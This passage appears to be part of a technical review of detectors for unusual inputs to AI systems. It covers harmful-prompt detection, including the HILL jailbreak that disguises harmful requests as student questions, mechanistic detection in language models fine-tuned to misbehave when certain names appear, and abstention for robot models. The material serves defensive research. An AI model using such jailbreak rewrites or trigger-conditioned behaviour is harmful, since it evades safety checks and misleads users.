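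They also tested T3 on HILL, a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 missed 2 of 46 prompts, but with such a small sample the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. The safe prompts were general ones from Dolly rather than real study questions, so T3 may have detected HILL's style of rewriting rather than harmful content.

Every method failed when the safe and harmful texts were very similar. The test used pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. The chosen responses served as ID and the rejected ones as OOD. Both groups contained profanity, and AUROC was about 0.5 for all detectors.

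A detector that misses few harmful prompts can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. A threshold that accepts 95% of safe prompts flags about 500 of them, so even if the detector catches all 10 harmful prompts, only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

Ganguly and colleagues also ran T3 on text as a language model generated it, but they measured only the speed. The detection results all come from existing datasets.

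### Detecting when a language model changes its behaviour

A detector can also examine a language model's internals. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like"). The reference set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with new names from both groups, and the detector had to pick out the Bob-like prompts.

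The simplest detector fits a Gaussian to a layer's activations on the reference questions and measures the Mahalanobis distance from it to a new question's activations. Other detectors use the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Johnston and colleagues also tried features other than activations, such as the estimated effect of each part of the network on the answer.

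Arithmetic was easy. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks for both models. Results on the other tasks were much less consistent:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

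Llama had not learned to behave differently with Bob-like names on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. It had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, but detection was still near chance. The reference questions may partly explain the poor result on populations, where "true" was the correct answer to all the easy questions and none of the hard ones. Even normal test questions therefore differed greatly from the reference set.

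Changing the detector made less difference than changing the task. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor were correlated at 0.97. Detection worked well only where the average activations for the two groups of names were far enough apart. Johnston and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian to the reference data and another to unlabelled test data, then refined both by EM. The refinement did not improve the average AUROC on any of the seven tasks that had results with and without it.

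A more flexible density didn't help either. On addition with Llama, a normalising flow's log-density had an average AUROC of 0.475, while the Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's output reached 0.994. The flow was trained on the model before fine-tuning, whereas the Mahalanobis distance used the reference questions. This suggests that what a density describes matters more than how flexible it is, although the volume term in the flow's density may also have contributed to the gap.

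Johnston and colleagues separated unusual prompts from wrong answers more directly than the prompt studies did. On some questions, the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the rule gives a wrong answer, so it flagged Bob-like prompts at least as well when the rule didn't change the answer. On modular addition, detectors had an average AUROC of 0.878 even though Mistral hadn't learned the faulty behaviour.

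Names alone explain part of this. Earlier versions of the datasets used a single name for each group, and adding more names made detection harder on most tasks. Flagging every use of a faulty rule could still be valuable, since a rule that gives the right answer now may fail later. But these AUROCs don't measure how well a detector finds wrong answers.

### Deciding whether a robot should act

With robots, researchers can see whether an unfamiliar input leads to failure. Izzo and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their detector is the three-component mixture described earlier, fitted to 64 PCA coordinates of the combined image and text features. The reference set consists mainly of situations in which the robot went on to succeed.

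Before the robot moves, a small network converts the distance to the nearest component into one of three decisions. "Act" runs the robot as usual, and "abstain" stops it. "Think" prompts the model to describe the scene and adds the description to the instruction. The detector then recalculates the distance, and the robot acts only if the new input is close enough to a component.

This network learns from failures as well as successes. Izzo and colleagues assigned successful attempts to "act" and failed ones to "abstain", and made examples for "think" by blending the features of the two. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the three decisions:

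| Input to the network | SmolVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture distance, images and text | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| Mixture distance, images only | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, images only | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| Mixture distance, text only | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| All four distances | 0.714 | 0.733 |
| Image and text features, no distance | 0.623 | 0.628 |

The fair comparison with nearest neighbours uses images only, and the mixture leads it by more than 0.10 on both models. As with the image classifiers, some of this lead may come from rescaling the features. The nearest-neighbour method also uses only the closest training example, which makes it sensitive to isolated examples. Both comparisons include the artificial "think" class, so they don't measure failure detection alone.

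In simulation, the robot abstained in 682 of 1,440 attempts, and 641 of those would have failed. It acted in the other 758, and the reported success rates imply that it failed in about 50 of them. About a third of the prevented failures came from SmolVLA on tasks with changed positions or goals, where it almost never succeeded, so a detector could do well there by always abstaining.

Izzo and colleagues also compared their method with logpZO, a failure detector based on a learned density and trained without failures. On modified tasks with π0, their method had an AUROC of 0.941 and logpZO had 0.809. Their method's use of failures in training may account for much of that difference.

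Tests on a real robot included 30 attempts at familiar instructions with unfamiliar objects placed nearby. The robot abstained in 15 of these attempts, 11 of which would have failed. In the other four, the robot could have completed the task despite the unusual scene.
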